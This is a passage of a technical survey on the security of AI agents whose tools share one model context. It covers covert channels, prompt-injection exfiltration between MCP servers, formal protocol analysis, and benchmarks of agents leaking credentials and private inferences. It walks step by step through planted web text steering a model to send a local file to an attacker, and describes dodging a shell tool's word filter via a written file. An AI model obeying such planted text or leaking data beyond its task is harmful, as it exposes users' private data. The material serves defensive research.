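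Miller and Shapiro find the same contrast in two Unix commands. The copy command `cp` receives two file names as text, so it needs permission to open any file the user might name. The command `cat` can do the same job with two files the user's shell has already opened, and it needs no other access.

Many agent tools work like `cp`. The model writes a file name or an address, and the tool looks it up using its own permissions. Prompt injection exploits this, since an email can supply a name that the tool then looks up with the permissions of the user's account. If the user wants help with a contract, the host could instead let the user pick the file and give the tool access to that file alone. The assistant could not then open the payroll folder, either by mistake or on an attacker's instructions, but it could still misuse the contract, for example by quoting a confidential clause to the wrong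 colleague.

### Confinement and covert channels

Sometimes a program needs private data to do its job but must be kept from passing it on. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data and be sure that nothing would leak to the program's owner. Lampson considered preventing leaks more tractable than making sure the program works properly, but pointed out that a leak is harder to notice than a wrong result because it usually leaves no evidence.

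Lampson sorted leaks into three kinds of channel. Storage channels are places the program can write to and an outsider can read, such as a temporary file. Legitimate channels carry information that has to leave anyway. Lampson's example is the bill for the service, where a program could encode private data in the amounts. Covert channels were never meant to carry information. For example, a program might alternate between heavy and light use of the machine while another program measures the machine's speed. The signal is noisy, but suitable coding can make it reliable, though perhaps slow.

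The office assistant has channels of all three kinds. It can write to the shared notes, put contract text into the address of a web page it requests, and vary the time between requests.

Complete isolation would close these channels, but Lampson dismissed it as impractical and proposed weaker rules. A confined program must keep no memory from one use to the next. It may call another program only if the customer trusts that program or can confine it too. An agent's deployer therefore has to trust a remote MCP server with whatever the agent sends it, since the deployer cannot confine a program on someone else's computer. Lampson also proposed that the customer, not the program, should determine what goes into legitimate and covert channels. A host could apply this rule to messages by letting the user fix the recipient and choose the wording from a template.

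A less demanding option is to accept some leakage and limit the rate. If the assistant can send an outsider only "yes" or "no", each answer reveals at most one bit, not counting any information carried by its timing. Whether this is good enough depends on the secret. At one bit a minute, a large archive would take centuries to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key would take just over two hours.

These results do not prove that an ordinary system has no leaks. Lampson doubted that anyone could rigorously identify every channel in a system of even moderate complexity. Miller and Shapiro exclude covert channels from their analysis, so finding no path in a permission diagram shows only that data cannot travel by the routes in the diagram.

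### Secure parts, insecure whole

Noninterference is a stricter standard than confining permissions. It requires that changing protected inputs cannot change what an unauthorised observer sees. *Romulus, a Computer Security Properties Modeling Environment* (Brackin, Foley and colleagues, 1996) describes a simple test for systems whose inputs completely determine their outputs. An analyst deletes all the secret inputs and checks that the public outputs stay the same. For systems that involve chance, researchers developed versions that test whether the public outputs ever let an observer rule out a possible secret input.

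McCullough (1988), in *Noninterference and the composability of security properties*, found that two systems can each have such a property and lose it when connected. Suppose programs A and B each count all the secret messages they send and receive. At a stop signal, each publicly announces whether its total is odd or even. Each sends a random number of messages, so neither announcement alone reveals anything about the messages received.

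When the programs are connected so that they send their messages only to each other and stop counting at the same moment, every message between them adds one to both totals, so the random part is the same on both sides. If A then announces "odd" and B announces "even", the public learns that an odd number of secret messages arrived from outside, although both programs work exactly as before.

The leak depends on messages going both ways. If B sent its messages somewhere else, its total would again include a random number that A's did not, and comparing the announcements would reveal nothing. *The composability of non-interference* (Zakinthinos and Lee, 1995) proved McCullough's conjecture that noninterference survives connection when there is no feedback, and gave a method for safely connecting systems with feedback.

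This result is awkward for agents because they work through feedback, with the output of one tool call shaping the next, often to the same tool. Feedback can also be hard to spot. Bishop (2009) gives an example in which two public programs send messages to a secret one through small buffers. A sender has to wait when its buffer is full, so the secret program can signal a 0 or a 1 to the senders by choosing which buffer to empty, even though it never sends them a message.

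Some stronger properties still hold when systems are connected. McCullough proposed one, restrictiveness, and showed in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990) that connecting restrictive systems always produces another restrictive system. Roughly, restrictiveness requires that a secret input arriving just before a public one not change which public outputs can follow. Program B fails this test because one more secret message just before the stop signal changes its announcement, and restrictiveness does not allow B to cancel the change by inserting another message before the signal.

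McLean (1994), in *A General Theory of Composition for Trace Sets*, recommends a simpler alternative called separability, under which any possible secret activity is compatible with any possible public activity. Separability also still holds when systems that satisfy it are connected. But it forbids public activity from influencing secret activity, as well as the reverse, so a system could not, for instance, record public activity in a log and send the log out on a secret channel.

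A vendor's proof that each component satisfies noninterference is therefore not enough for a deployer who connects the components. The deployer needs either a property that still holds when components are connected or an analysis of the connected system. Rafnsson and Sabelfeld's *Compositional Information-flow Security for Interactive Systems* shows that the version of noninterference that several practical programming tools enforce can also fail when two secure programs run side by side.

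Software updates can cause the same kind of failure without any new connection. McLean notes that a correct implementation of a secure design may be insecure, because programmers often replace a choice that the design left open with a fixed one. If an update made program A always send exactly ten messages, A would still follow its design, but its announcement would now reveal whether it had received an odd or even number of messages.

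## Tools that share one model context

MCP keeps servers apart, so a server that fetches web pages cannot send requests to one that reads files. But the output of both servers enters the same model context, so text from one can affect how the model uses the other.

### How text from one server uses another's permissions

*Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that the security firm Snyk published in 2025. A host connects to two MCP servers. One fetches web pages. The other converts documents into Markdown, a plain-text format, and can open files on the user's computer to do so. The user asks for a summary of a web page.

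1. The model requests the page. The fetching server returns it, including a hidden passage written by an attacker.
2. The host adds the page to the context.
3. The model follows the hidden passage as an instruction and asks the converting server for a local file.
4. The converting server returns the file, and the host adds that to the context too.
5. The model calls the fetching server again and sends the file's contents to an address the attacker controls.

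Every message in this exchange is well formed, the configuration allows every call, and neither server gains a permission. The model is nevertheless a confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler. The attacker has no permissions but uses those of both servers through text that influences which calls the model makes.

Testing each server for bugs would not prevent the leak, because both servers work as their developers intended. Isolating the converting server from the user's files would prevent it, but then the server could no longer convert those files. Consent for the whole task does not help much, because a user who asked for a summary did not thereby agree to a file transfer. Logs are hard to interpret, because each entry records an ordinary action and only the sequence is suspicious. The same route can also send private data to the wrong place without an attack.

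### The lethal trifecta

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, June 2025) gave this kind of combination a name that others adopted. Willison is a software developer who had earlier coined the term "prompt injection". The trifecta is access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. These are the three inputs to the leak rule in the office assistant example. Users can check for them without knowing about particular attacks.

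By then, researchers had demonstrated such leaks in more than a dozen products, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft's Copilot. Vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which data got out. A vendor can do this because it knows which tools its product includes. Willison complains that MCP encourages users to combine tools from many sources, and then no vendor can close the route.

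One tool can supply more than one of the three ingredients. Email, for example, contains private data and lets anyone send text to it. Outgoing routes are especially easy to overlook, and even a tool that only loads images from the web counts as one. In the 2025 GitHub case, a single MCP server supplied all three ingredients, so a deployer who only counted servers would have missed the risk. An attacker could post an issue (a public bug report or request) in a public repository. An agent that read the issue while working for someone with access to a private repository could then copy private data into a public one.

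Model Context Protocol's maintainers describe risk as a property of the session rather than of any single server. Whether a tool for searching email is safe, they note, depends on what else the agent has access to. In their example, an agent has access to a calendar server and a tool that runs code, and an attacker has planted text in the description of a calendar event.

The trifecta covers only data theft. Planted text can get an agent to delete files or make a payment if the agent reads untrusted content and has a tool that can do the damage. The trifecta also does not indicate how likely a leak is. Willison thought there was "a very good chance" that a model would obey a planted instruction, and newer models resist much better, but an attacker can often try again. If a filter catches 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, the chance that at least one of twenty gets through is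 about 64%. Willison advised people who assemble their own tools to avoid the trifecta entirely.

### Toxic flow analysis

Checking for the trifecta by hand becomes tedious as the number of tools grows. In July 2025, Invariant Labs (2025), Snyk's research division, released an early version of a program that automates the check. The method, toxic flow analysis, builds a graph of the order in which an agent might use its tools. Each tool has labels for properties such as how far to trust its output and how sensitive its data is. The program then looks for sequences that would violate security and scores them. It can analyze the installed tools alone or also use records of what agents did.

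To find possible data leaks, Invariant Labs' scanner looks for three kinds of tools: those that return untrusted content, those that expose private data, and "public sinks", which can send information to an attacker. In the two-server case, the fetching server would be labeled as both a source of untrusted content and a public sink, and the converting server as exposing private data. The scanner could flag the pair before anyone had written a malicious page.

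The result depends on the quality of the labels, and MCP does not supply all of them. Its four behavioural hints cover whether a tool only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is harmless, and whether it deals with outside parties, but none marks private data. GitHub and OpenAI staff co-wrote a proposal for trust and sensitivity labels, which was still a draft when the MCP project reviewed it in March 2026. Many servers also omit the existing hints. The default is then to treat the tool as destructive and open to the outside world, but hosts vary in how strictly they apply this.

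Worst-case labels lead to false alarms. Suppose the office assistant's host rejects any message to an outside address. A scanner that labels every messaging tool a public sink will still report a leak that the host would block. Warnings also multiply, because a configuration with twelve tools that expose private data, ten that return untrusted content and eight that can send data out has 960 possible combinations of the three. These aren't 960 separate problems, since removing the eight tools that can send data out would eliminate them all.

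The analysis misses any component that is not on its list. Snyk described an attack that started from text in Jira, a system for tracking work requests, and went through tools built into the Cursor code editor. Snyk's scanner would have missed this attack because it covered only the MCP servers that users had installed themselves. Snyk then added an option to include Cursor's built-in tools, and its current scanner also examines skills. A scan can also go out of date if a server later changes its tools.

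There is little independent evidence of how well the method works. In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks called it promising but "still in its early stages". By April 2026 Thoughtworks regarded it as a primary technique for examining agents, but still listed it under "Assess", below the techniques it recommends for trial or adoption.

### How the review grows

Invariant Labs argues that a proper review must consider every possible combination of tools, because an agent may use any of them together. A set of n tools has n(n − 1)/2 pairs and n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 triples, so thirty tools make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Reviewing the triples alone, at ten minutes each, would take one person about 17 working weeks. A thirty-first tool would add 30 pairs and 435 triples. Thirty tools have more than a billion combinations of all sizes. These counts still exclude differences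 in call order and repeated use of one tool, such as the model's two uses of the fetching server.

Labels reduce the work of checking thirty tools for the trifecta from 4,060 judgements to thirty. A reviewer labels each tool once and sees whether all three labels appear somewhere in the set. For the same reason, Spera's closure calculation does not need to test every subset. Labels save this work only for dangers that somebody has already written down as a rule. Other interactions depend on details of how two tools work.

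*Agent Smith in Action* (Zha, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of such a detail. One tool runs shell commands but refuses any that contain certain dangerous words. Another tool on the same server writes files. The first tool doesn't check the contents of a file that a command runs, so the agent can write a forbidden operation to a file and then run the file. Neither tool's code refers to the other, so ordinary program analysis finds no link between them.

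SCAN-MCP, the program that Zha and colleagues built to find these links, reads the source code of a server's tools and uses a language model to propose ways one tool might affect another. Fixed checks then discard implausible proposals. The program examined 10,121 servers with 90,200 tools and produced 27,123 reports, of which 8,422 (31%) involved chains of tools. Nobody has confirmed most of these reports. For a sample of 100 servers, analysts tried to reproduce every report in an isolated environment and succeeded with 105 of 130 single-tool reports and 19 of 20 chain reports. In all 19 chains, running only the last tool did not reproduce the effect, so the earlier step mattered.

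Twenty chain reports are a small sample, and the test measures how often a report is right, not how many chains the program overlooks. The program also considers only tools on the same server, so it would miss the two-server case. Extending it across servers would bring back the growth in pairs that Zha and colleagues worked to control.

### AgentThread

A protocol could, in principle, rule out dangerous sequences for every host that follows it. Zheng and colleagues tested whether current agent protocols do so. Their framework, AgentThread, released in June 2026, covers MCP and four others:

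- Agent-to-Agent (A2A), for delegating work between agents
- Agent Network Protocol, built around verified identities
- Agent Communication Protocol, for managing agents, which is now archived
- Agent Client Protocol, for connecting to coding agents

AgentThread breaks each specification into clauses and records whether each is mandatory, recommended or optional, or whether the specification doesn't say. With some human help, it translates the clauses into TLA+, a formal language that describes a system as a set of states and the steps allowed between them. These include the steps of an attacker who can plant text in tool results, overstate a tool's permissions, or extend authority as agents delegate to one another. Zheng and colleagues then express security obligations as conditions that must hold in every state, such as that untrusted text never leads to a file write. The program TLC explores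 the states and, if it reaches one that breaks an obligation, prints the steps that led there. Where suitable software exists, AgentThread replays those steps against it.

To study combinations, the researchers joined pairs of models with a "bridge", which represents the host or coordinator that carries data between the two. They checked 43 security obligations across eight combined models, and 30 failed.

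| Combination | Obligations | Failed | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP and A2A | 9 | 7 | The bridge increases an agent's authority |
| MCP and MCP | 7 | 5 | Planted text passes along a chain of servers |
| MCP and Agent Communication | 4 | 3 | An action avoids the consent step |
| A2A and Agent Communication | 5 | 3 | The two protocols define authority differently |
| A2A and A2A | 4 | 2 | Authority grows as groups of agents connect |
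| MCP and Agent Client | 6 | 4 | Planted text leads to an action on the user's machine |
| Agent Network and MCP | 4 | 3 | A verified sender passes on unsafe content |
| Agent Network and A2A | 4 | 3 | Verified identity does not limit delegation |

When MCP and A2A are combined, a coordinator passes unchecked text from an MCP tool to other agents as part of a task, and one agent ends up with more authority than it was originally given. Neither protocol's log shows the whole sequence, because the coordinator is outside both. The problems with unchecked text and delegation already exist in MCP and A2A respectively, but planted text increases an agent's authority only when the two protocols are connected.

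Zheng and colleagues chose the obligations themselves, and many cover matters that the specifications don't address, so the 30 failures are not all violations of a specification. Twelve of the obligations are positive controls, which check that the bridge follows its own contract, for instance by not inventing a login. The other 31 describe risks at the boundary between protocols, and between 18 and 30 of them failed, depending on how many of the controls held.

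TLC searched only up to 12 operations, with few participants. The model of MCP and A2A, for instance, had two sessions, three agents, three capabilities and eight messages. A counterexample found within these limits is conclusive for the model, since anyone can follow the steps and see the obligation fail. An obligation that passes might still fail at the thirteenth operation or with a fourth agent, so a pass does not prove safety. The search also covered only pairs of protocols, because triples would have made the number of states much larger.

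Whether a counterexample applies to a real product depends on how well the TLA+ model matches that product. Zheng and colleagues have a separate category for failures caused by errors in their own models, and they model each possible reading of an ambiguous clause. The models allow planted text to influence later actions without representing how a language model thinks. This is the right assumption for finding a bound, but it means the counterexamples show what the protocols fail to prevent and don't measure how often an agent would do it.

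The study also includes 80 tests on real software, but most cover a single protocol. Sixty-four test the protocols' software kits separately, and seven test three official MCP servers. Only nine test combinations, four on chained MCP servers and five on MCP with the Agent Client Protocol. Four of those five inspected code rather than running an attack. The evidence for the other six combinations comes only from the models.

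The study reports problems in 35 of the 55 possible pairings of a single protocol with a security check. Ten pairings passed, and the other ten did not apply or went unchecked. The tests reproduced at least 12 of the problems, but the paper's tables are inconsistent about several others.

Zheng and colleagues also recorded who is supposed to enforce each control. In 18 of the 32 gaps they identified, a specification made somebody responsible for a control but the software kit had no mechanism to enforce it. The identity check in the Agent Network Protocol was the only security-relevant control with both an owner and working enforcement. They found no owner for behaviour that crosses protocols. In the two-server case, the fetching server's developer can fix network bugs and the converting server's developer can fix file bugs, but neither can impose a rule that fetched text must not trigger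 a file transfer, so a researcher who discovers the problem may have nobody to report it to.

### What the MCP specification now requires

Zheng and colleagues used the November 2025 version of MCP, and the maintainers released a new one on 28 July 2026. In the specification, "MUST" marks a requirement and "SHOULD" a recommendation that developers can depart from with good reason. Much of what would help in the two-server case is a recommendation.

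Consent is the clearest example. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), there SHOULD always be a person who can refuse a tool call. Hosts SHOULD also ask for confirmation of sensitive operations and show the user what they are about to send. Seeing the outgoing request would have given the user a chance to notice the file's contents in it. Model Context Protocol's draft overview for the July version uses stronger wording, saying that hosts "must obtain explicit user consent before invoking any tool". But this "must" is in lower case, and the same page gives such words formal force only in capitals. The page also says that the protocol cannot enforce its security principles.

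A server that has declared support for change notices SHOULD send one when its list of tools changes, but only subscribed hosts receive it. The July version adds that the list MUST NOT differ between connections or change as a side effect of another request, although it may depend on the caller's login. A server that follows the rules therefore cannot wait for a particular call and then reveal a new tool. The rules on tools do not require the host to ask the user again when a tool changes.

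Authorisation requirements are stricter. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) requires each server to reject any access token that was not issued for it, and forbids it to pass a host's token on to another service. Some servers log in to an outside service under one identity for all their clients. These servers must get the user's consent for each newly registered client, since otherwise an attacker's client could benefit from an approval the user gave earlier. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls this a confused deputy problem, with the server rather than the model as the deputy.

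These rules stop one server from reusing a token at another. They would not have stopped the two-server leak, because every call in it could have carried a valid token. A token shows which client is calling and what that client may do, but not whose text led the model to make the call. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) also limits the framework to servers reached over HTTP, which excludes servers that run as local programs and communicate another way.

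Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) explains that the new version also removes sessions from the protocol. This makes one of AgentThread's findings out of date, that a credential remained valid after its session closed. A server that needs to remember something between calls now returns an identifier, such as a shopping basket number, and the model includes it in later calls. If the server has no login, anyone who has the identifier can use it. Because the identifier is in the shared context, the model could also copy it into a call to a different server. Model Context Protocol advises making such identifiers hard to guess and having them expire. Expiry would limit how long a copied identifier is useful, but neither measure would prevent the copying.

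One mandatory rule, that servers MUST "sanitize tool outputs", does seem to address planted text directly. Zheng and colleagues found that MCP's software kit did no sanitising, and five test injections passed through it unchanged. They count this as a violation of the specification, which is a little harsh because the rule applies to servers, not the kit, and does not define sanitising. Removing harmful code from a web page is a familiar task, but planted instructions are ordinary sentences. A server that deleted every instruction would also delete legitimate ones, such as the steps in a recipe.

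The architecture description in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification gives the host control of interactions between servers, so Zheng and colleagues' claim that nobody is responsible is slightly too strong for MCP used on its own. But the description does not specify which interactions the host should prevent. One host might block outgoing calls once the context contains both untrusted text and private data, while another might allow them all, and a deployer can connect the same two servers to either host.

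## Data leaks between tools when nobody is attacking

An agent can send private data to the wrong place even when every server is trustworthy and nobody has planted malicious text. Suppose a user asks the office assistant for a report on how the company's systems are running. The assistant opens an internal admin page that shows a database password beside the figures, and it copies the password into the report. Anyone who can open the report can now see the password. The deployer could not have prevented this by withholding a permission, because the assistant had to read the page and write the report to do its job.

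### Counting copied secrets

*MCPHunt* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents leak data between tools when nobody is attacking. The test agent connects to eight MCP servers, which handle files, version control, a database, stored notes, web requests, a browser, a shell and time zones. The workspace contains fake credentials in realistic formats, such as keys for a payment service. The agent gets 147 ordinary tasks, such as migrating a project or writing a deployment script. A program records every tool call and reports a leak if the agent reads a fake credential and later writes the same text somewhere else.

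Exact matching makes the count easy to check, but it misses secrets that the agent rewords, encodes or summarises. To estimate how much they had missed, Li and colleagues had a language model read 150 runs in which the program had found nothing. The model flagged 12 of them. None contained a whole credential, but four contained fragments and eight named a secret's type or location.

Five models did 723 runs each, or 3,615 in all. The main results come from 387 of each model's runs, and the rest were controls. One control repeated 108 of the tasks with different fake credentials. GPT-5.4 leaked in 25.9% of those tasks with the original credentials and 20.4% with the replacements. That difference could be chance, so the leaks do not seem to depend on the particular credentials used.

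### Tasks that require copying a secret

Sometimes the user's request requires the agent to copy a secret. For example, an agent told to copy everything in a project to a new folder must include the passwords. Li and colleagues separated 21 tasks that require copying a secret from tasks that ask for something derived from the data, such as a summary or a script. GPT-5.4 copied a credential in 81.0% of runs where the task required it and 13.5% of runs where it did not. The researchers call the unnecessary copies policy-violating and use the rate of these copies as their main measure of safety.

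| Model | Policy-violating rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 11.5% | 85.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 13.5% | 78.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 27.1% | 77.8% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 36.5% | 71.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 41.3% | 92.2% |

Some of these violations are debatable. By default, a task counts as requiring a copy only if its prompt uses a phrase such as "export all". One task asks the agent to make sure a database is in sync with an online team directory that lists each user's access key. GPT-5.4 copied keys across, which many users would say they had asked for. The marked values also include email addresses, so putting an administrator's address in a status report counts the same as leaking a password. Other cases are clear failures. In a task much like the office assistant's report, GPT-5.4 copied a database password and a service key into the report in all three runs.

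### Pathways, models and hosts

Li and colleagues also sorted the tasks into nine pathways, according to where the secret starts and where it could end up.

| Pathway | GPT-5.4, all tasks | GPT-5.4, copying not required | MiniMax-M2.7, all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web page to local file or database | 74.4% | 66.7% | 84.6% |
| Through several systems in turn | 46.2% | 12.5% | 59.0% |
| File to file | 30.8% | 0.0% | 76.9% |
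| Database to exported file | 28.2% | 15.2% | 41.0% |
| Configuration file to script | 20.5% | 20.5% | 30.8% |
| Version history to file | 15.4% | 8.3% | 74.4% |
| File or database to shell command | 12.8% | 12.8% | 41.0% |
| File to document | 2.6% | 2.6% | 35.9% |
| Secrets met by chance during other work | 0.0% | 0.0% | 5.1% |

GPT-5.4's range of 0% to 74.4% includes tasks that require copying; without them, the range is 0% to 66.7%. Results may be worst for web pages because the agent receives the whole page. A database query can leave out the column that holds the keys, but a web page mixes keys with ordinary figures, so the model has to remove the keys itself.

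The pathway predicted policy-violating leaks better than the AI model did. Li and colleagues fitted statistical models to 1,440 runs where copying was not required. Using the pathway alone gave 62.2% of the improvement in fit that using both factors gave, while using the AI model alone gave 32.0%. They caution that these shares are descriptive and do not show how much of the leakage each factor causes. The shares also depend on which AI models and tasks the study included. Adding a sixth AI model that never leaked would probably have raised the AI model's share, and each pathway has only 15 tasks. The AI model can still matter a great deal on a single pathway. GPT-5.4 leaked from version history in 15.4% of runs, and MiniMax-M2.7 did so in 74.4%.

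The comparison also used the same host for every model, so it doesn't show how the host affects leaks. *AgentRaft* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five hosts with the same model and tools. In a typical task, the user asks the agent to send an auditor a payment's date and amount, but the file tool returns the whole record and the agent sends the card number too. Agents sent outsiders more than the user wanted or the task needed in 11.7% of runs with Claude Code and 33.6% with Codex, with the other three hosts in between. Changing the host can therefore lower the rate, but leaks occurred with all five.

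Private data can also reach tools inside a company that should not receive it. In *ToolPrivacyBench*, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recorded which tools received each private fact in business tasks. A patient's symptoms, for example, belong in the clinical record but not in a payment request. The nine agents they tested scored above 92% for task completion, but about half the private facts that did not belong in a support ticket ended up in one. Tickets and handover notes have free-text fields, where an agent can write whatever it has read.

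### Better instructions and a guard

One reply is that the fault lies with the model, not the configuration, because a more careful model would leave the password out. There is good evidence for this. Li and colleagues took the task where GPT-5.4 had leaked in all three runs and added a rule about redacting secrets. The model then leaked in none of three runs and still finished the report each time. GPT-5.4 can evidently redact a web page, but does not do so by default.

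They tried three sets of instructions on the full range of tasks: a brief privacy reminder, rules naming the kinds of values to redact, and a detailed explanation with examples of safe reports. GPT-5.4's policy-violating rate was 13.9% with no added instructions, 8.1% with the reminder, 1.4% with the rules and 0.3% with the detailed explanation. It completed 80.5% of tasks with the detailed explanation and 79.4% with no added instructions.

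The effect was smaller in other models. In a smaller comparison that included tasks requiring copying, the detailed explanation cut GPT-5.4's leaks by 92% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash's by 75%. MiniMax-M2.7's leaks fell by only 47%, and it still leaked in 26.9% of runs. The brief reminder made no difference to DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

The completion rate probably includes some incomplete copies. The published totals imply that GPT-5.4, given the detailed explanation, copied a credential in only 8 of the 60 runs where the task required it, down from 48. Users who asked for a complete copy of a project may therefore have received one without its credentials. The study would still count such a task as completed, because it checks whether the agent read the source and produced the requested file, not whether the file is complete.

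Even a leak rate of 0.3% reduces the risk without guaranteeing a limit, because the host will still write the password into the report if the model ignores the instructions. That rate is one run in 288, so an agent that did a thousand such tasks a day would leak three or four times a day.

A guard outside the model could limit these leaks. Li and colleagues tested a simple form of information-flow control that stops the agent from writing credentials it has read. The pilot covered only DeepSeek-V4-Flash and the web-page pathway, with 39 pairs of runs. The share of runs with a leak fell from 79.5% to 51.3% (95% confidence interval for the drop: 10.8 to 48.8 percentage points), with no clear change in task completion.

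The guard failed in more than half the runs, perhaps because it did not monitor every source. In an earlier, less well-controlled comparison, all the remaining leaks were on the web-page pathway. Credentials on that pathway also arrived through the web-request server, which the guard did not monitor. Li and colleagues have withdrawn their claim that the guard eliminated unsafe writes for four of the five models, because nothing in their data reproduced it.

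### Inferring a secret instead of copying it

A guard that caught every copy of private data would still not stop an agent from working out a secret and stating it in new words. *Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an assistant preparing a weekly expense report for the user's manager. The bank statement shows a restaurant charge, and the calendar shows a matching lunch. The contact list identifies the guest as a recruiter at a competitor, and the search history includes a query about whether non-compete agreements are valid. The assistant concludes that the user may be looking for another job and mentions it in the report. No tool returned that conclusion, so a guard that looks for copied text would have nothing to match.

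Their benchmark, TOP-Bench, contains 1,000 synthetic cases of this kind. In each case, two to five tool results together support a sensitive conclusion that the task does not require, but no single result does. This makes it a joint rule in Spera's sense. Each of those results also contains something the task needs, so removing one of the tools would block the task as well as the inference. The deployer would instead need a tool that returned only what the task needs.

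Six models completed 98.0% of the tasks on average, and stated or clearly implied the sensitive conclusion in 88.6%. The leakage rate rose from 78.7% when the conclusion depended on two results to 93.4% when it depended on five. Instructions helped much less than with copied credentials. None of the three privacy instructions that Qiao and colleagues tried brought the average leakage rate below 86% with reasoning switched off, though the best brought it to 69.8% with reasoning on. Training one model further cut its rate from 78.4% to 64.8% on a separate test set.

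Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that these figures do not measure how often assistants make such inferences in ordinary use. They started from each conclusion and built the tool results to support it. In one case printed in full, one result contains a code and another contains a legend explaining it. The supposedly sensitive conclusion is that someone "has packet addressing signals in a network communication trace", which few people would mind having disclosed. Matching a code to its legend is also much easier than guessing that someone wants a new job. Language models also judged what counted as a leak, although human reviewers agreed with about 90% of the judgements they checked.

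Sometimes the recipient infers confidential information that a message leaves out. Staab, Wollschläger and colleagues (2026), in *PrivacyFlow*, describe a meeting agenda that didn't mention the confidential audit behind the meeting, but the manager under review could deduce it from references to deviations from a procedure and "remediation actions". *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model refuses to reveal a secret in its context, its ordinary answers still carry some information about it. According to the survey *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), few defences address leaks that come from combining or inferring information, and those few are the least mature.

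### Newer models and longer jobs

MCPHunt tested models older than today's leading ones, in synthetic workspaces without email or cloud storage. *AgentCIScope* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on 936 tasks involving email, documents, calendars and other applications, also in synthetic workspaces. Leakage rates ranged from 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 in Claude Code to 94.4% for Gemini 3.8 Flash in Google's agent software. These rates are not comparable with MCPHunt's, because *AgentCIScope* worded its tasks to encourage oversharing, for example by asking for a briefing that needed no other documents.

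On average, the agents leaked credit-card information 17.1% of the time and personal preferences 84.7% of the time. A key or a password is recognisable wherever it appears, but whether a preference is private depends on who will read it. MCPHunt's credentials may therefore be among the easier secrets for a model to protect.

Small leak rates also add up over a long job. Staab and colleagues gave agents sequences of about six related tasks. Gemini 3.8 Flash got through 89.5% of individual tasks without a detected leak, but only 52.9% of whole sequences, close to the 51% expected if each task carried the same independent risk. When the model was given a general instruction to protect privacy, the 89.5% figure fell to 86.3%. The instruction changed the per-task rate by at most 3.2 percentage points in any of the three models tested with it.

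Having the agent plan, before acting, what each recipient should learn worked better. It cut the number of tasks with a leak by 53% to 80% across six models. But no program enforces the plan, so the agent can still share information the plan left out.

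## Plugins and skills installed together

Few people plan the whole set of tools their agent ends up with. They install skills and plugins (add-ons to the host, often with their own tools) one at a time, usually from a public registry that checks each one separately. In March, the office assistant's user might install a skill for reading expense files, and in May another for posting updates to an outside website. Both can pass the registry's checks, but together they let the assistant post the expense files to that website.

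### How a registry vets a skill

ClawHub, the public registry for OpenClaw, audits every release of a skill. According to OpenClaw's *Security Audits*, the audit mainly checks whether the skill's name, description, requested access and actual content fit together. A skill that publishes posts needs access to an account, so the audit does not count that request as malicious. The audit uses the skill's instructions, files, declared permissions and metadata, along with scanner findings and context from the publisher. None of this describes what else the user has installed. A pass means the audit found no visible issue above low risk, and OpenClaw warns that it is not a guarantee.

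Scanners often disagree even about a single skill. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) compared three scanners on 67,453 ClawHub skills. The first, VirusTotal, combines the results of about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. The second is a static analyser that searches code and text for risky patterns. The third, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, assesses a skill's instructions and the access it declares. Only 0.69% of the skills were flagged by all three, and 81.9% of those flagged at all were flagged by just one.

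The scanners look for different things. VirusTotal flagged 72.8% of the 206 skills that the registry's final review judged malicious, while SkillSpector flagged 6.8%. SkillSpector flagged 75.3% of the 25,504 skills that the review judged merely suspicious. A language model, usually GPT-5.5, made those final judgements, so the percentages do not show how often each scanner was right.

Using three scanners should catch bad skills that any one would miss. But Koc and colleagues note that none of the three fully observes what an agent does when it runs a skill, and all three examine skills one at a time.

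### Permission manifests

A host can also limit what each component can do, whether or not it looks safe. *Securing AI Agent Execution* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2025) introduces AgentBound, which does this for MCP servers, many of which otherwise run with all of the user's access. Each server comes with a manifest, a file that lists the kinds of access the server needs, such as reading files, making network connections or using the camera. These are chosen from a fixed set adapted from Android's permissions.

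A server starts with no access. Before it runs, the user narrows each general permission to something specific, such as one folder or one web address. AgentBound then runs the server in a container, an isolated environment with only the approved folders and settings. A firewall blocks every address the user has not approved.

The container enforces these limits whatever the model does. In one test, a server tried to steal a login key. Blocking the network stopped the server from sending the key, though it could still read it. Leaving the key file out of the container stopped the server from reading it at all. Another server posed as a map service and quietly switched to a different address, which the firewall blocked. The container added less than a millisecond per operation on average.

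AgentBound does not stop the misuse of an action that the manifest allows. One test server only provided the time, but its tool description contained instructions for the model to redirect cryptocurrency payments made through a different server. The time server needed no forbidden access, and the payment server made a permitted payment to the wrong recipient.

Manifests also do not prevent leaks between servers that share a context. If one server may read only the contracts folder and another may send data only to a supplier's website, the two manifests limit what the servers can read and where they can send it. But neither manifest can prohibit sending contracts to the supplier, because each covers only one server.

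Many servers need both file and network access even when installed alone. Bühler and colleagues used language models to generate manifests for 296 popular servers. Of these servers, 83.1% needed outgoing network access and 74.1% needed to read files, so at least 57% needed both. For those servers, the protection depends on how narrowly the user limits the folders and addresses they can reach.

The generated manifests seem fairly accurate, although the published figure of 80.9% is based on few replies. The researchers sent manifests to the developers of 96 servers. Seventeen accepted them, four rejected them, four were still discussing them, and 71 did not reply. The 80.9% is the 17 who accepted out of the 21 who gave a definite answer.

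AgentBound covers MCP servers but not the agent's built-in tools. It also has nothing to run in a container when a skill is only text, because the agent follows the text using the tools it already has.

### Updates after approval

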